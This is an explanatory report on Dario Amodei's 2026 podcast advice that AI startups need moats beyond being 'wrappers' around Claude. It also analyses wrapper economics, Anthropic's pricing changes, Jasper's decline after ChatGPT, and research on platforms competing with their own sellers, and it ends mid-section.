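# Dario Amodei's warning about AI "wrapper" startups, and the businesses he said could last

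## What Amodei told Nikhil Kamath, and how it was reported

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI system Claude. In February 2026 he recorded a conversation in Bangalore with Nikhil Kamath, an Indian investor who hosts the podcast *People by WTF*. Kamath asked him what young Indian founders could build with AI, and whether Anthropic would eventually take over any product of theirs that worked. Amodei replied that a startup should "establish a moat" and should not be just a "wrapper" around Claude, and he named some fields where he thought a small company could last. Kamath released the episode on 24 February.

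Amodei came to AI from biology. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript of the episode, he recounts a first degree in physics, a doctorate in biophysics and a research post at Stanford's medical school, then jobs at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he led research for several years. He and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. During the interview, Kamath put the company's value at $380 billion to $400 billion and its yearly revenue at $15 billion. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* (2026) put the company's value at $1.8 trillion when its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

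In his notes to the episode, Kamath introduces himself as co-founder of the stockbroker Zerodha and the investment firm Gruhas. He told Amodei that he speaks mainly to aspiring entrepreneurs in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Technical Intensity Of India Unique* reported that Amodei also spoke at Anthropic's Builder Summit in the city, where he told about 250 developers that the company's Indian revenue had doubled in four months. According to The Week's *Entrepreneurial energy and technical acumen is unique in India* (2026), Anthropic's new India team would help both startups and large companies design and build products on Claude. Anthropic therefore hoped to have the founders in Kamath's audience as customers.

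The disagreement between the two men involves a few trade terms. Here, a *model* is a large AI system, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that takes in text and other data and produces text, code or actions. Anthropic trains its own models and makes money from them in two ways. It sells access through an *API*, a paid connection that lets another company's software send requests to the model and get answers back. It also sells users *first-party products*, which are finished products under its own name. The most relevant one here is Claude Code, a programming tool. The *application layer* is what outside companies build for users on top of a model they did not train.

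A *moat* is an advantage that protects a company's revenue because competitors cannot easily copy it. A *wrapper* is an application that adds little to someone else's model beyond an interface and some prompts, which are written instructions the application sends to the model with the user's request. People mostly use the word as a put-down. Rutan (2026), in *AI Wrapper*, a glossary entry for founders, notes that critics apply it sometimes fairly and sometimes lazily, depending on what the company has built beyond the call to the model. Whether a product is a wrapper is therefore a matter of degree, and there is no agreed line between a wrapper and a proper product.

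### The exchange

The passage on startups lasts a few minutes and comes shortly before the fifty-minute mark. Amodei and Kamath had just discussed India's IT services companies, which build and run software for clients. Amodei thought that as software became easier to write, some of these companies' moats would disappear and others would matter more. Kamath was not persuaded. He expected AI agents, models set up to carry out long tasks with software tools, to eventually manage business relationships too. He then asked what his audience could do in AI, and what would be "an actual opportunity".

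Amodei pointed to the application layer. He said Anthropic releases a new model every two or three months, and each one makes possible some product that would have failed on earlier, weaker models. Founders, he said, should ask what they could make with the API that others could not.

Kamath then imagined building an application on Claude in JP Nagar, a Bangalore neighbourhood, and having it do well for a while. It was "but a matter of time", he said, before Anthropic would want that revenue for itself, and Anthropic would improve on the application in ways he never could. He asked what would stop Anthropic from taking the business three or six months later. He had heard the same worry from friends at Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers. They had built on OpenAI's models and did not know how easily OpenAI could do what they were doing.

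Amodei began by saying that he would advise any business to have a moat. "You shouldn't just be a wrapper," he said, describing a founder who offers people a way to interact with Claude, prompts it a little, or builds "a little bit of a UI" (a user interface) around it. Such a product has no moat, but he said founders should not worry about Anthropic "in particular" taking the revenue, because anyone could take it and it was "not super valuable" in the first place.

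This claim is narrower than the one Kamath had asked about. Kamath had imagined a successful application that only Anthropic, with its model and its money, could crush, whereas Amodei was describing a wrapper so easy to copy that it hardly matters who copies it. On successful applications, Amodei said that Anthropic would find the work difficult in some fields, such as biology and financial services, and did not want to specialise in it. He would not promise that Anthropic would never build first-party products, and said it had already done so in coding.

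Over the whole conversation he named these protections:

- **Biological expertise:** startups that use Claude for biological discovery know a field that most of Anthropic's staff do not.
- **Regulatory knowledge in finance:** a company has to learn a large body of rules before it can serve the industry.
- **Human relationships and institutional knowledge:** consulting and IT companies know their clients and know how their clients' institutions work.
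- **The physical world:** models had so far done little in it.

He acknowledged that coding was the exception. Anthropic's engineers write code all day, made Claude Code for their own use, and learned what a good tool needs by using it.

Amodei mentioned biology and finance in his answer about startups. He discussed relationships and the physical world separately, a few minutes earlier when the subject was large Indian IT companies, and again a few minutes later when Kamath asked what a 25-year-old should study. The distinction matters for founders because a new startup lacks the client relationships that an established consulting company can rely on. Amodei was also less sure that relationships and physical work would remain advantages. He said it was "possible, maybe even likely" that AI would surpass most people at both physical work and the human touch in the long run.

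The finance example was awkward from the start. Earlier in the same conversation, when Kamath mentioned that he used Claude to research stocks, Amodei told him that Anthropic had a version of Claude optimised for financial services. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Anthropic launched products for investment banking and human resources on the day the episode came out. The example is consistent with these products if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would leave the regulated part of the work to others, but he did not make that distinction himself.

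Kamath asked what Anthropic would do in future to an application that succeeded, but Amodei talked mostly about who worked at Anthropic in February 2026 and what they knew. A company can hire biologists and compliance lawyers if the revenue is worth the trouble, so Amodei was describing a cost to Anthropic. Kamath did not press him on how much revenue would justify it.

Amodei repeated the general idea in May at an Anthropic event for the finance industry. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts SaaS Pivot as AI Coding Surges*, he said that companies of any significant size had moats other than their code and would have to rely on them as software became cheaper to write. He also said that new moats might appear that nobody could yet imagine. He had told Kamath much the same about moats "that we haven't thought about".

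### What each man had at stake

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its API, which Amodei called "such a flourishing business" in the same answer. A startup that takes his advice and builds on the application layer pays Anthropic whether or not it ever makes a profit. His warning against wrappers runs somewhat against Anthropic's financial interest, since wrappers pay for the API too. That interest is plainer in his reassurance that Anthropic is no special danger to startups, which any supplier that competes with its customers would like them to believe. The reassurance may still be correct, at least for products that anyone could copy in a weekend, but founders have reason to want better evidence than Amodei's word.

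The same goes for his reply when Kamath returned to the subject some minutes later. Kamath asked whether founders should always choose an open-source model, which they could run without depending on Anthropic, to keep the revenue. Amodei, whose company was then selling one of the most capable models on the market, answered that many such models, especially the Chinese ones, did better on published tests than in real use. He added that customers cared so much about quality that, within a range, "price doesn't matter that much".

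Kamath is an investor who gains if Indian startups keep the revenue they earn. Early in the interview he described himself as an outsider with no stake in the competition among AI companies. Later he mentioned that he was investing in an Indian data-centre business and spoke of the people at Harvey as friends. He flagged one interest unprompted, saying that he might sound "a bit self-serving" before he argued that India should let its stock markets flourish. He has since become more pessimistic about the market. Hindustan Times' *‘Raise capital now’* (2026) reported in October that he was urging startups to raise money at once, because by his estimate investors were putting about $1 trillion a year into AI while AI brought in only $100 billion to $200 billion.

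### What the press made of it

Most of the coverage passed over Amodei's startup advice. He had compared the arrival of human-level AI to a tsunami that people on the shore explain away as a trick of the light, and NDTV's *'An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One’s Ready'* and The Free Press Journal's agency report, *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), both led with that comparison. Angelo's article was about Amodei's unease at the concentration of power in a few AI companies.

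One news article was devoted to the wrapper remark. Telecomlive's *Here’s what Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says startups should not be doing* reproduces the article's opening lines, and the site Infinity Compliance carries a much longer text with the same quotation. Neither copy names the original outlet or reporter. The advice to founders in the article differs slightly from the advice in the transcript.

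The main difference is that the article's quotation leaves out Amodei's remark about not fearing Anthropic in particular and his comment that the revenue is not worth much. It goes from the founder's little interface straight to "anyone can eat that revenue", joining the two with the word "Then", which he does not say at that point in the transcript. The article's first sentence warns that startups without moats could lose out to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. That is not false, since "anyone" includes Anthropic and OpenAI, but it singles out the competitors that Amodei had told founders not to single out. The cut also removes the most self-interested thing he said in the passage, so readers cannot judge it.

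Smaller differences between the article and the transcript are harder to settle. The article has "be just a wrapper" where the transcript has "just be a wrapper". The article also makes the words about lacking a moat part of the imaginary founder's pitch, as if some interfaces around Claude had a moat and this one did not. In the transcript, they are Amodei's own verdict on all such products. But the transcript, from The Singju Post, is edited. It has "going to" where the article has "gonna", and it spells one program's name as both OpenClaw and OpenCloud within a few lines. The reporter may well have been closer to the speech on single words and punctuation. However, an editor who tidies grammar does not usually invent a whole sentence about Anthropic, so Amodei probably did say the sentence that the article omits.

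The longer text on Infinity Compliance also attributes Kamath's argument to Amodei. According to the article, Amodei specified that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would want to build products that compete with startups that are only wrappers, for the revenue. It was Kamath who said that Anthropic would go after the revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic would not rule out building its own products, and he explained Claude Code by pointing to his engineers' experience with it.

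Mehta's *AI's 'Tsunami'*, an article on the stock-alert site Whalesbook, puts "thin wrappers" in quotation marks as Amodei's critique, but Amodei does not use the phrase anywhere in the transcript. The site warns that some of its content may be AI-generated, and the article has headings, such as "THE SEAMLESS LINK (Flow Rule)", that look like leftover drafting instructions. Quotations from the article need checking before they are repeated.

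Telecomlive's headline, *‘Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer,’ warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, fairly summarizes a longer answer, but it leaves out his further claim that AI would eventually do software engineering from end to end as well.

### Perplexity, 90,000 startups and the 70–80%

Three other items in the Infinity Compliance article come from its writer. One is the description of Perplexity, the AI search company run by Aravind Srinivas, as similar to a wrapper. Amodei did not mention Perplexity, and the only startup either man named in the exchange was Harvey.

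The second is a count of 90,000 AI startups worldwide, which the article credits to the consulting firm Ascendix. The number comes from Ascendix's *How Many AI Companies Are There in the World?* (2026), which gives 90,904 as the number of AI *companies* of every kind. The same page gives a range of 10,000 to 58,000 for startups, depending on the definition, and later puts the number of AI companies at about 70,000. Ascendix sells AI consulting and counts consultancies like itself among AI companies. *How Many AI Companies Are There?*, from StartUs Insights, whose business also includes such counts, lists 212,230 companies and 62,184 startups. These totals differ too much to support an estimate more precise than tens of thousands of AI startups, and perhaps fewer.

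The third is the claim that 70–80% of these companies are wrappers, for which the article cites only "media reports". No particular report can be identified as the source. The nearest earlier figure is 73%, from an investigation of 200 startups by a writer named Kusireddy that circulated widely in November 2025. According to Development Corporate's summary, Kusireddy traced the software behind each product and found that 73% of the companies had a material gap between what they claimed and what they had built. This finding is about honesty in marketing, and doesn't show how many of the companies were wrappers or lacked a moat, since a wrapper can be open about being one and a company that exaggerates its technology can still have a moat. The headline of TBPN Digest's *73% of AI startups are secretly just OpenAI wrappers* (2025) nevertheless presented the figure as the share of startups that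 were wrappers, though its summary added that the method's soundness was disputed.

A figure of about 70% also came from India, based on roughly 4,000 applications to a startup programme run by Google and the investment firm Accel. But Winsome Marketing traces that figure to a TechCrunch article of 15 March 2026, nearly three weeks after the podcast. The figure covers only applicants to that one programme, most of them presumably at an early stage.

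## A simple app built on Claude, and how it loses its revenue

Kamath never said what his imaginary app in JP Nagar would do. Suppose it drafts replies to customers' emails for small shops, and each shop pays the founder $20 a month. When an email arrives, the app sends Claude instructions, the shop's price list and the customer's message, and Claude returns a draft. Anthropic charges the founder for each *token* (a word or part of one) that Claude reads or writes, and charges more for the tokens it writes. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

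### What one subscriber costs

If each draft takes 4,000 tokens of input and 400 of output, a shop that answers 500 emails a month uses 2 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model. The shop costs the founder $4 for input and $2 for output, or $6 a month. That leaves $14 of the $20, a 70% *gross margin* (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers). Hosting and card fees would lower the margin slightly.

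A shop with five times as many emails costs $30 a month to serve and still pays $20, so the founder loses $10 a month on it. The business can absorb the loss from a few such shops. If one shop in ten is that busy, the average cost per shop is $8.40 and the margin is 58%. Anthropic does not have this problem with the founder, because the founder's API bill rises with every token. Sacra puts usage-based charges at 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

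Now a rival offers the same service for $10. If the founder matches the price, a quiet shop brings in $4 a month after model costs instead of $14. Halving the price has cut the gross profit from that shop by more than two-thirds. If one shop in ten is busy, the overall margin is 16%, and if one in six is busy, the margin is zero. The rival can also cap its $10 plan at 500 emails. Quiet shops then leave for the cheaper plan, while the busy ones, which lose the founder money, stay.

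The choice of model matters more than any of this. The table shows the monthly cost of serving a quiet shop (500 emails) and a busy one (2,500) on four Claude models at November's list prices, along with the margin on the quiet shop.

| Model | Quiet shop | Busy shop | Margin at $20 | Margin at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.30 | $1.50 | 98.5% | 97% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $6 | $30 | 70% | 40% |
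| Opus 5.5 | $12 | $60 | 40% | −20% |
| Fable 5.2 | $24 | $120 | −20% | −140% |

A rival that finds Haiku 5.5 good enough for shop emails keeps $9.70 of every $10. The founder can save money on Sonnet too, through prompt caching, Anthropic's discount on text that an app sends repeatedly. If three-quarters of each request were the same instructions and price list, at best the quiet shop would cost a little over $3 and the busy shop about $16, which would make the busy shop profitable for the founder.

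a16z's *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche*, from a venture capital firm that invests in AI applications, argues along these lines that low margins are usually a passing stage. Companies start with a cheap unlimited plan, then add a dearer plan with limits, charge for use beyond them, and send some of the requests to smaller models. That deals with the busy shop. It does not deal with the rival, who can do all of the same things.

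Costs may also rise as apps take on more work. Gartner (2026), a research company, forecast in August that the cost of model use per agent workflow would grow more than fivefold through 2028 even as model prices fell, because products will take many steps where they used to take one. A fivefold increase is as large as the difference between the quiet shop and the busy one. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of over 300 executives at software companies, describes a company that budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task and saw the cost pass $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected their work.

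### Four ways to lose the revenue

Copying is the simplest way for the app to lose its revenue. A competitor needs only similar instructions and a web page to show the drafts on, and it pays the same list prices. This is the case Amodei had in mind when he said anyone could take a wrapper's revenue. Easy copying also means cheaper models bring the founder no lasting gain, since every rival gets the same price cut on the same day and competition forces them all to pass the saving on to the shops.

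A better model can do the job without the app. Part of the app's value is in fixing what goes wrong when a shopkeeper asks Claude for a reply, and each new release leaves less to fix. In The Singju Post's transcript, Kamath says he had already connected Claude to his email, calendar and files. A shopkeeper who does the same can ask for replies directly. A Claude Pro subscription costs $20 a month, the same as the app, and can be used for other tasks too.

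Anthropic can also build the feature on purpose. Sacra lists editable documents and slides inside Claude, and a design tool for page layouts and branded material, which a startup might have built on the API. The founder pays $6 for usage that Anthropic gets at cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. If the shop were typical, its $6 of usage would cost Anthropic about $3.50, and probably less, since that spending covers more than answering customers' requests. Anthropic could also include the feature in the shopkeeper's existing subscription. Cost is only one factor in a model company's decision to enter a market.

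The last danger is a change in price or terms, which can hurt the founder even if Anthropic never competes with the app. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* records an increase that nearly took effect. Anthropic had announced $2 and $10 as an introductory price for Claude Sonnet 5, to rise to $3 and $15 on 1 September 2026, and then cancelled the increase. The higher price would have raised the quiet shop's cost from $6 to $9 and, at the rival's price of $10, cut the margin from 40% to 10%.

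List prices can also mislead. Anthropic's newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens. Sonnet 5.5's list price is a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's $3 and $15, but the bill for the same emails falls by only about 13%.

#### The billing change of June 2026

The best-known dispute over terms in 2026 concerned tools whose users bring their own Claude subscription, unlike the JP Nagar app, whose founder pays for the API. On 13 May Anthropic announced that it would split subscription usage in two from 15 June. Zed (2026), a code-editor company, explained the plan to its affected users the next day. Chat and Claude Code in the terminal would keep their usual limits. Use through outside tools, or through Anthropic's Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on Claude), would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan. Once that credit ran out, the user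 would pay API rates.

Anthropic's reason was heavy use, as with the busy shop. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reports that outside tools such as Conductor and OpenClaw had begun running on these flat-rate subscriptions, and that their heavy use disrupted the pricing. Anthropic had already restricted OpenClaw and similar tools before it announced the wider rule. It could start charging for them by use, as the founder can with a busy shop, and the tools' makers had no say in it.

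The change never took effect. Anthropic paused it on 15 June, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), and use through outside tools continued to count against ordinary subscription limits. *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now*, on DevOps.com, said the reprieve was probably temporary. But when Anthropic next updated its notice, on 7 October, it kept the old arrangement and added a monthly API credit for developers. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* sets the credit for the two Max plans at $100 and $200 a month, and says that subscribers may spend it on their own apps. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan get no credit, but a founder on the $100 plan could use theirs to serve sixteen quiet shops.

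So the much-reported change worried developers for a month but cost them no money. It did show that they might get only about a month's notice of a change. Anthropic gave the same notice when it withdrew a faster setting for one of its older models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* announced that withdrawal on 30 October and said that requests using the setting would return an error from 30 November. The suggested replacement was cheaper, but developers still had to rewrite every app that used the old setting before then.

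Governments can also cut off access to a model, which is a bigger risk for a founder in Bangalore than for one in San Francisco. Tushar Mehta (2026) writes in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* that the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds days after its release in June, cutting off users in other countries. Access returned around the start of July. An Indian app that could run only on Fable 5 would presumably have stopped working in between.

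### Jasper after ChatGPT

Jasper, which sold AI-written marketing copy, is the standard example of a wrapper that lost sales to its own supplier. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, dates Jasper's launch to January 2021, when it offered templates for Facebook and Google advertisements on top of OpenAI's GPT-3. In its first year it reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. Sacra's *AI writing goes enterprise* estimates that this had grown to $72 million by November 2022, at a gross margin of about 60%. Many of the early customers were freelancers who weren't native English speakers and resold the text at a markup on sites such as Upwork.

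OpenAI released ChatGPT that month. Jasper cost about $50 a month, while ChatGPT was free, and a better version later cost $20. Sacra writes that Jasper's revenue flattened or declined as individuals and small businesses switched. In the summer of 2023 the company cut its revenue forecast for the year by at least 30% and laid off staff, according to Maginative's *Jasper Appoints New CEO and Cuts Internal Valuation as AI Growth Slows*. It also lowered its internal valuation to about $1.2 billion, from $1.5 billion when it raised money in 2022. Its chief executive and chief technology officer both stepped down that September.

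There was no sign of this in Jasper's healthy gross margin, which measures what a company keeps from the customers it has. Jasper was keeping 60% in the month ChatGPT appeared. The case is also some evidence against Amodei's advice not to worry about the model company in particular. Jasper had still grown by 70% while competitors sold much the same product, including Copy.ai, which had grown by 346% to $10 million. Jasper's revenue stalled only when the supplier of its model offered a good writing tool to everybody. The copycats did Jasper much less damage than the model company did, though this is one company's history, at a time when the whole market was growing fast.

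Jasper survived by selling to different customers. EMARKETER's *What should marketers know about Jasper?* quotes Jasper's co-founder Dave Rogenmoser, who said in 2023 that the company had gone from a writing assistant to a tool for whole marketing teams. Everything-PR's *Jasper AI* describes a product rebuilt around brand style, compliance and work by several people at once, and lists Boeing and UPS among the buyers.

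Jasper's current size is uncertain. Latka, a database of software companies, gives revenue of $120 million in November 2023 and $88 million in June 2025, while Everything-PR gives $55 million for 2024. None of these figures is audited. Latka's 2023 figure fits badly with a forecast that Jasper had just cut, and Everything-PR dates the change of chief executive nine months later than Contrary Research does. If the later estimates are anywhere near right, Jasper is about as big as it was when ChatGPT came out, although the market has grown many times over.

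### A new model every two or three months

Amodei is optimistic because he thinks a new model every two or three months keeps creating openings for new products. Some critics expect the API to become a commodity, meaning that buyers will see no difference between suppliers and choose the cheapest. Amodei told Kamath that these critics overlook the "expanding sphere of what is possible". His argument covers both Anthropic's API business and the founders who build on it, but the evidence is much better for the claim about Anthropic's business.

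Anthropic's customers do pay for quality. Fable 5.2 costs eighty times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, and that gap would make no sense if buyers thought the models were interchangeable. Sacra, drawing on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose 47%, to $17 billion, because customers used the models so much more. In ICONIQ's survey, the share of companies using Anthropic's models rose from 51% to 81% in six months. ICONIQ, an investment firm, has an interest in that number because it led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and co-led another.

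The same figures also show how easily customers can switch model providers. The companies in the survey used 3.3 providers on average, and a company that can adopt Anthropic in six months can drop it about as quickly. Sacra describes customers shifting work between Anthropic and OpenAI as each new release changes which model is best at a task, while OpenAI cuts its API prices aggressively. *The Builder's Economy* (2026), an article on the same survey by SaaStr, a media company for software founders, adds that the share of companies using open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) rose from 37% to 40%, while the share using licensed APIs fell from 85% to 80%.

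Older abilities get cheap very fast. Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens, and its successor costs ten cents, at least for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Routine work, which is what most simple wrappers do, is increasingly a commodity, even though the newest models are not. The cost of running an app that answers shop emails will fall towards nothing, and the price it can charge will probably follow.

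Founders all get a new model on the same day, so the first company to notice that it can now build a product that was impossible a month earlier gets only a head start. The same release can also open a market for one company and close it for another. At Haiku 5.5's prices, a firm that sells accounting software to shops could add email replies for 30 cents a customer and give them away, which would put a $20 app that sells the same feature out of business. Jasper experienced both effects, since GPT-3 created its market and ChatGPT took much of it away 22 months after Jasper launched.

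Two or three months is also a short time to earn back the cost of finding customers. Suppose the JP Nagar founder spends $42 on advertising for every shop that signs up. At $14 a month, a shop covers that cost in three months, which is about the time between new Claude models. After the rival's price cut, the shop brings in only $4 a month, and covering the cost takes more than ten months. By then Anthropic will have released three to five more models, any of which might make the app unnecessary. The founder has to use the head start to get something that the next model won't give every competitor.

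Amodei described the API business as "constantly in motion" and "constantly in churn", and meant it as a strength. It is one for Anthropic, because when a startup fails, whoever takes its customers will probably need tokens too. The API can therefore flourish for years even if most of the companies that pay for it do not last.

### Margins and survival across the industry

The JP Nagar app's 70% gross margin is higher than most real companies manage. In ICONIQ's survey from the second quarter of 2026, the average gross margin on AI products was 45% in 2025, and executives expected 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. At 53%, the founder would keep $10.60 of each $20 subscription. SaaStr attributes the improvement to cheaper model use, better routing of requests between models and larger scale, and says pricing power had little to do with it. If so, competitors can achieve much of the same gain.

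Companies that only build applications seem to do worse than average. SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*, which covers ICONIQ's previous survey in January, reports a margin of 45% for them and 53% for companies that work on both models and the product. Many companies have stopped absorbing the cost of heavy users. Among those that charge by consumption, 84% pass at least part of the token bill on to customers, and 15% pay all of it themselves.

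The executives reported that AI products brought in 32% of their companies' sales in 2025, and they expected 42% in 2026. SaaStr points out that this figure leaves out companies that sell almost nothing but AI, as a new startup would. It also gives a $10 million company the same weight as a $2 billion one. Few of the surveyed companies are likely to be simple wrappers, since 58% adapt the models they use, by further training or in other ways. Some of the surveyed companies are in ICONIQ's own portfolio.

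The executives are moving in the direction Amodei recommended. Industry-specific products are now the most common kind, at 43%. Among the uses companies are targeting, financial services rose from eighth to third and healthcare from eleventh to fifth. ICONIQ says this is because a product embedded in a real workflow seems harder to displace. The survey shows which markets companies are pursuing, but most of these efforts are too recent to have succeeded or failed.

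Nobody appears to have published a survival rate for companies built on other firms' models. A survey of executives cannot supply one, because it leaves out companies that have closed. This omission also makes the margins look better, since the average would rise whenever the weakest companies shut down, even if no surviving company improved.

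## When a supplier competes with its customers: Amazon, Android and Anthropic

Kamath expected Anthropic to compete for the revenue of any customer that succeeded, while Amodei thought the company would find specialised fields inefficient to enter. The same question has come up on Amazon's website and in Google's and Apple's app stores, where economists have studied what happened.

### Amodei's reasons for staying out, and for going in

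Amodei's argument is about opportunity cost. An Anthropic engineer who spends a year learning insurance rules loses a year of work on Claude, and a better Claude brings in money from insurers, hospitals and banks alike. Anthropic should therefore enter a field only if its staff would earn it more there than by improving the model. Most markets that can support a startup are too small for that. Sales of $10 million a year would be a success for a founder in Bangalore, but at the end of October 2026 Anthropic was taking in about that much every hour.

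Amodei had given a fuller account around mid-2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison asked how Anthropic decided which fields to enter itself. Amodei said Anthropic was "a platform company first" and compared it to the cloud businesses that rent out computing. He gave two reasons for it to build its own products anyway. A company that sells only an API does not see how people use its model, and may not know how the model needs to improve. Large traditional companies also find an API hard to build on, and want a finished app or at least a kit.

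Neither reason depends on how much revenue a particular startup has. Anthropic might enter a small field to learn from its users, or enter a startup's market because big companies had asked for something easier to use. Amodei added that Anthropic worked on science and medicine "out of proportion to its immediate profitability" because it thought the work worthwhile, which complicates his later reassurance to biology founders. When Collison suggested that Anthropic would never make a Claude for oil and gas exploration, Amodei did not rule it out, saying only that Anthropic was not working on one and would not put it ahead of other uses.

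### Which products Amazon began to sell

There are famous cases on Kamath's side. Netscape made a web browser for Windows until Microsoft, which owned Windows, drove it out with Internet Explorer. But famous cases are a poor guide to the odds, since nobody remembers the programs that Microsoft left alone. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, counted both kinds on Amazon, which sells goods itself and lets outside sellers list theirs on the same site. (Complementors are companies that sell on, or build for, somebody else's platform.)

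In June 2013 Zhu and Liu sampled 0.5% of Amazon's listings for electronics, household goods, toys and sports equipment, and found 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered. By April 2014, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them, or 3%. At that rate, about one product in six would face competition from Amazon within five years. Many sellers would have dropped their products by then anyway. More than 40% had stopped offering them by April 2014, both among the products Amazon had entered and among similar ones it had not.

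So Kamath's "but a matter of time" is too strong for an ordinary product. Amazon did not choose at random, however. Zhu and Liu estimated how much each feature changed the odds that Amazon would enter, holding the other features constant:

| Feature of the product | Change in the odds of entry |
|---|---|
| Average rating above 4, compared with no ratings | +25% |
| Twice as many outside sellers | +22% |
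| Price twice as high | +18% |
| Main seller lists twice as many products | +8% |
| Shipping cost twice as high | −7% |
| Main seller uses Amazon's warehouses and delivery | −8% |
| Sales rank twice as far from the top | −10% |
| One more answer a month from sellers to shoppers' questions | about −10% |

The chance of entry was low to begin with, so these effects are small in absolute terms. Doubling the number of sellers would raise a 3% chance to about 3.6%. Large differences in popularity had a bigger effect. The estimated odds of entry were about one and a half times as high for a product ranked 1,000th in sales as for one ranked 16,000th.

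Kamath was right about the direction. Amazon went for popular, expensive and well-reviewed products, and Zhu and Liu conclude that it mainly wanted to capture more of the profit, rather than to replace products that disappointed shoppers. It was also more likely to enter when many sellers already offered a product, probably because such a product is easy to source. This is bad news for wrappers. Amodei told founders not to worry about Anthropic in particular, since anyone could copy a wrapper, but Amazon was more likely to sell products that many others could sell too.

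The last row of the table supports Amodei. Sellers can answer shoppers' questions on Amazon's product pages, and Zhu and Liu used the number of answers as a measure of the effort a product takes to sell. If the estimate holds over a wide range, the odds of Amazon starting to sell a product itself are only about a third as high when the product needs ten answers a month as when it needs none. Amazon would have had to learn enough about the product to answer the questions itself.

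Zhu and Liu point out that the same pattern has another possible explanation, which their data cannot separate from the first. Amazon may have stayed out so that sellers would keep making the effort. Intel seems to have reasoned this way. Field studies that Zhu and Liu cite found that it generally avoided competing with companies that built devices around its processors, because those companies would not have made the large investments required if they had expected Intel to follow them into the market. The explanations differ in how long a founder would be protected. If the difficulty of the work keeps a supplier out, the protection ends when the work gets easy, but a supplier that wants its customers to keep investing will stay out for as long as it needs them.

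Answering questions takes far less investment than running a compliance department. Amazon could also enter a market by ordering the same item from the same manufacturer, while Anthropic has to build a product. Both differences suggest that specialist work protects a software company better than it protected Amazon's sellers.

Amazon's entry hurt sellers but did not usually put them out of business. Sellers were six percentage points more likely to drop a product if Amazon had started selling it. Those who had competed with Amazon on at least one product also cut the total number of products they listed by 24% compared with sellers who had not. Shoppers benefited, since shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average and prices were about the same.

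### How Android developers reacted

Outside companies can also change their plans before the supplier enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform‐owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers whose markets Google looked likely to enter. As the threat grew, these developers did less to improve the threatened apps, raised their prices, and shifted their innovation to other apps. That seems sensible, since they could earn what they still can from the old product while starting on another.

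Wen and Zhu think the threat may have pushed developers into less lucrative areas, though it may also have saved them from building another app like the existing ones. Amodei's refusal to rule out first-party products is a mild threat of the same kind, so it could discourage founders and their investors even in fields that Anthropic never enters.

A platform owner's entry into a market is not always bad for everyone else. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, a study of 6,620 Android apps, found that outside developers innovated substantially more after Google entered the market for photo apps in 2015. In *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace*, Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023) found that Apple's own new apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, but did not find the same on Android. These results are about whole groups of apps, so they offer limited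 reassurance to the founder of one app. Innovation can rise across a category while some of the companies in it fail.

### One model for many fields

Amazon had to find a supplier and buy stock for each new product, although it could use the same warehouses for all of them. A model company has already paid for the most expensive part of its products, the model. The same Claude model can draft a contract and reconcile a company's accounts. To enter a new field, Anthropic may need to add little more than instructions and connections to the software that people in the field already use.

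Anthropic did this on a large scale shortly before the Kamath podcast came out. In late January 2026 it released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for legal work. Bloomberg estimated that software, financial-services and asset-management companies lost about $285 billion in market value within days, according to *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026). The fall reflects investors' fears and is not evidence that customers had left. But the release shows that Anthropic could enter several fields at once, which weakens the argument from opportunity cost. If a first version takes a small team a few weeks, a market does not have to be large to be worth trying.

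Amazon tended to avoid products that needed a lot of explaining, which seems to have protected some of its sellers. A capable model also weakens that protection, because Claude can explain a product for a fraction of a cent. It is harder to reduce the work of taking responsibility for wrong answers, satisfying regulators, and persuading cautious companies to change how they work. Amodei told Collison on Cheeky Pint that companies with 10,000 or 100,000 employees take time to change even when their chief executives understand what AI could do for them. Anthropic has to wait for those companies just as a startup does. The efficiency argument is strongest where most of the work happens outside the software, and weakest for an app like the one in JP Nagar, where Claude already does nearly everything.

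Amazon's sellers had little power to retaliate against a much larger company. Founders have more, because their apps can send requests to a different model, and the legal-software company Spellbook has already switched suppliers. Anthropic therefore has to weigh what it could earn in a customer's market against what it would lose if the customer left.

### What Anthropic owes, and to whom it sells

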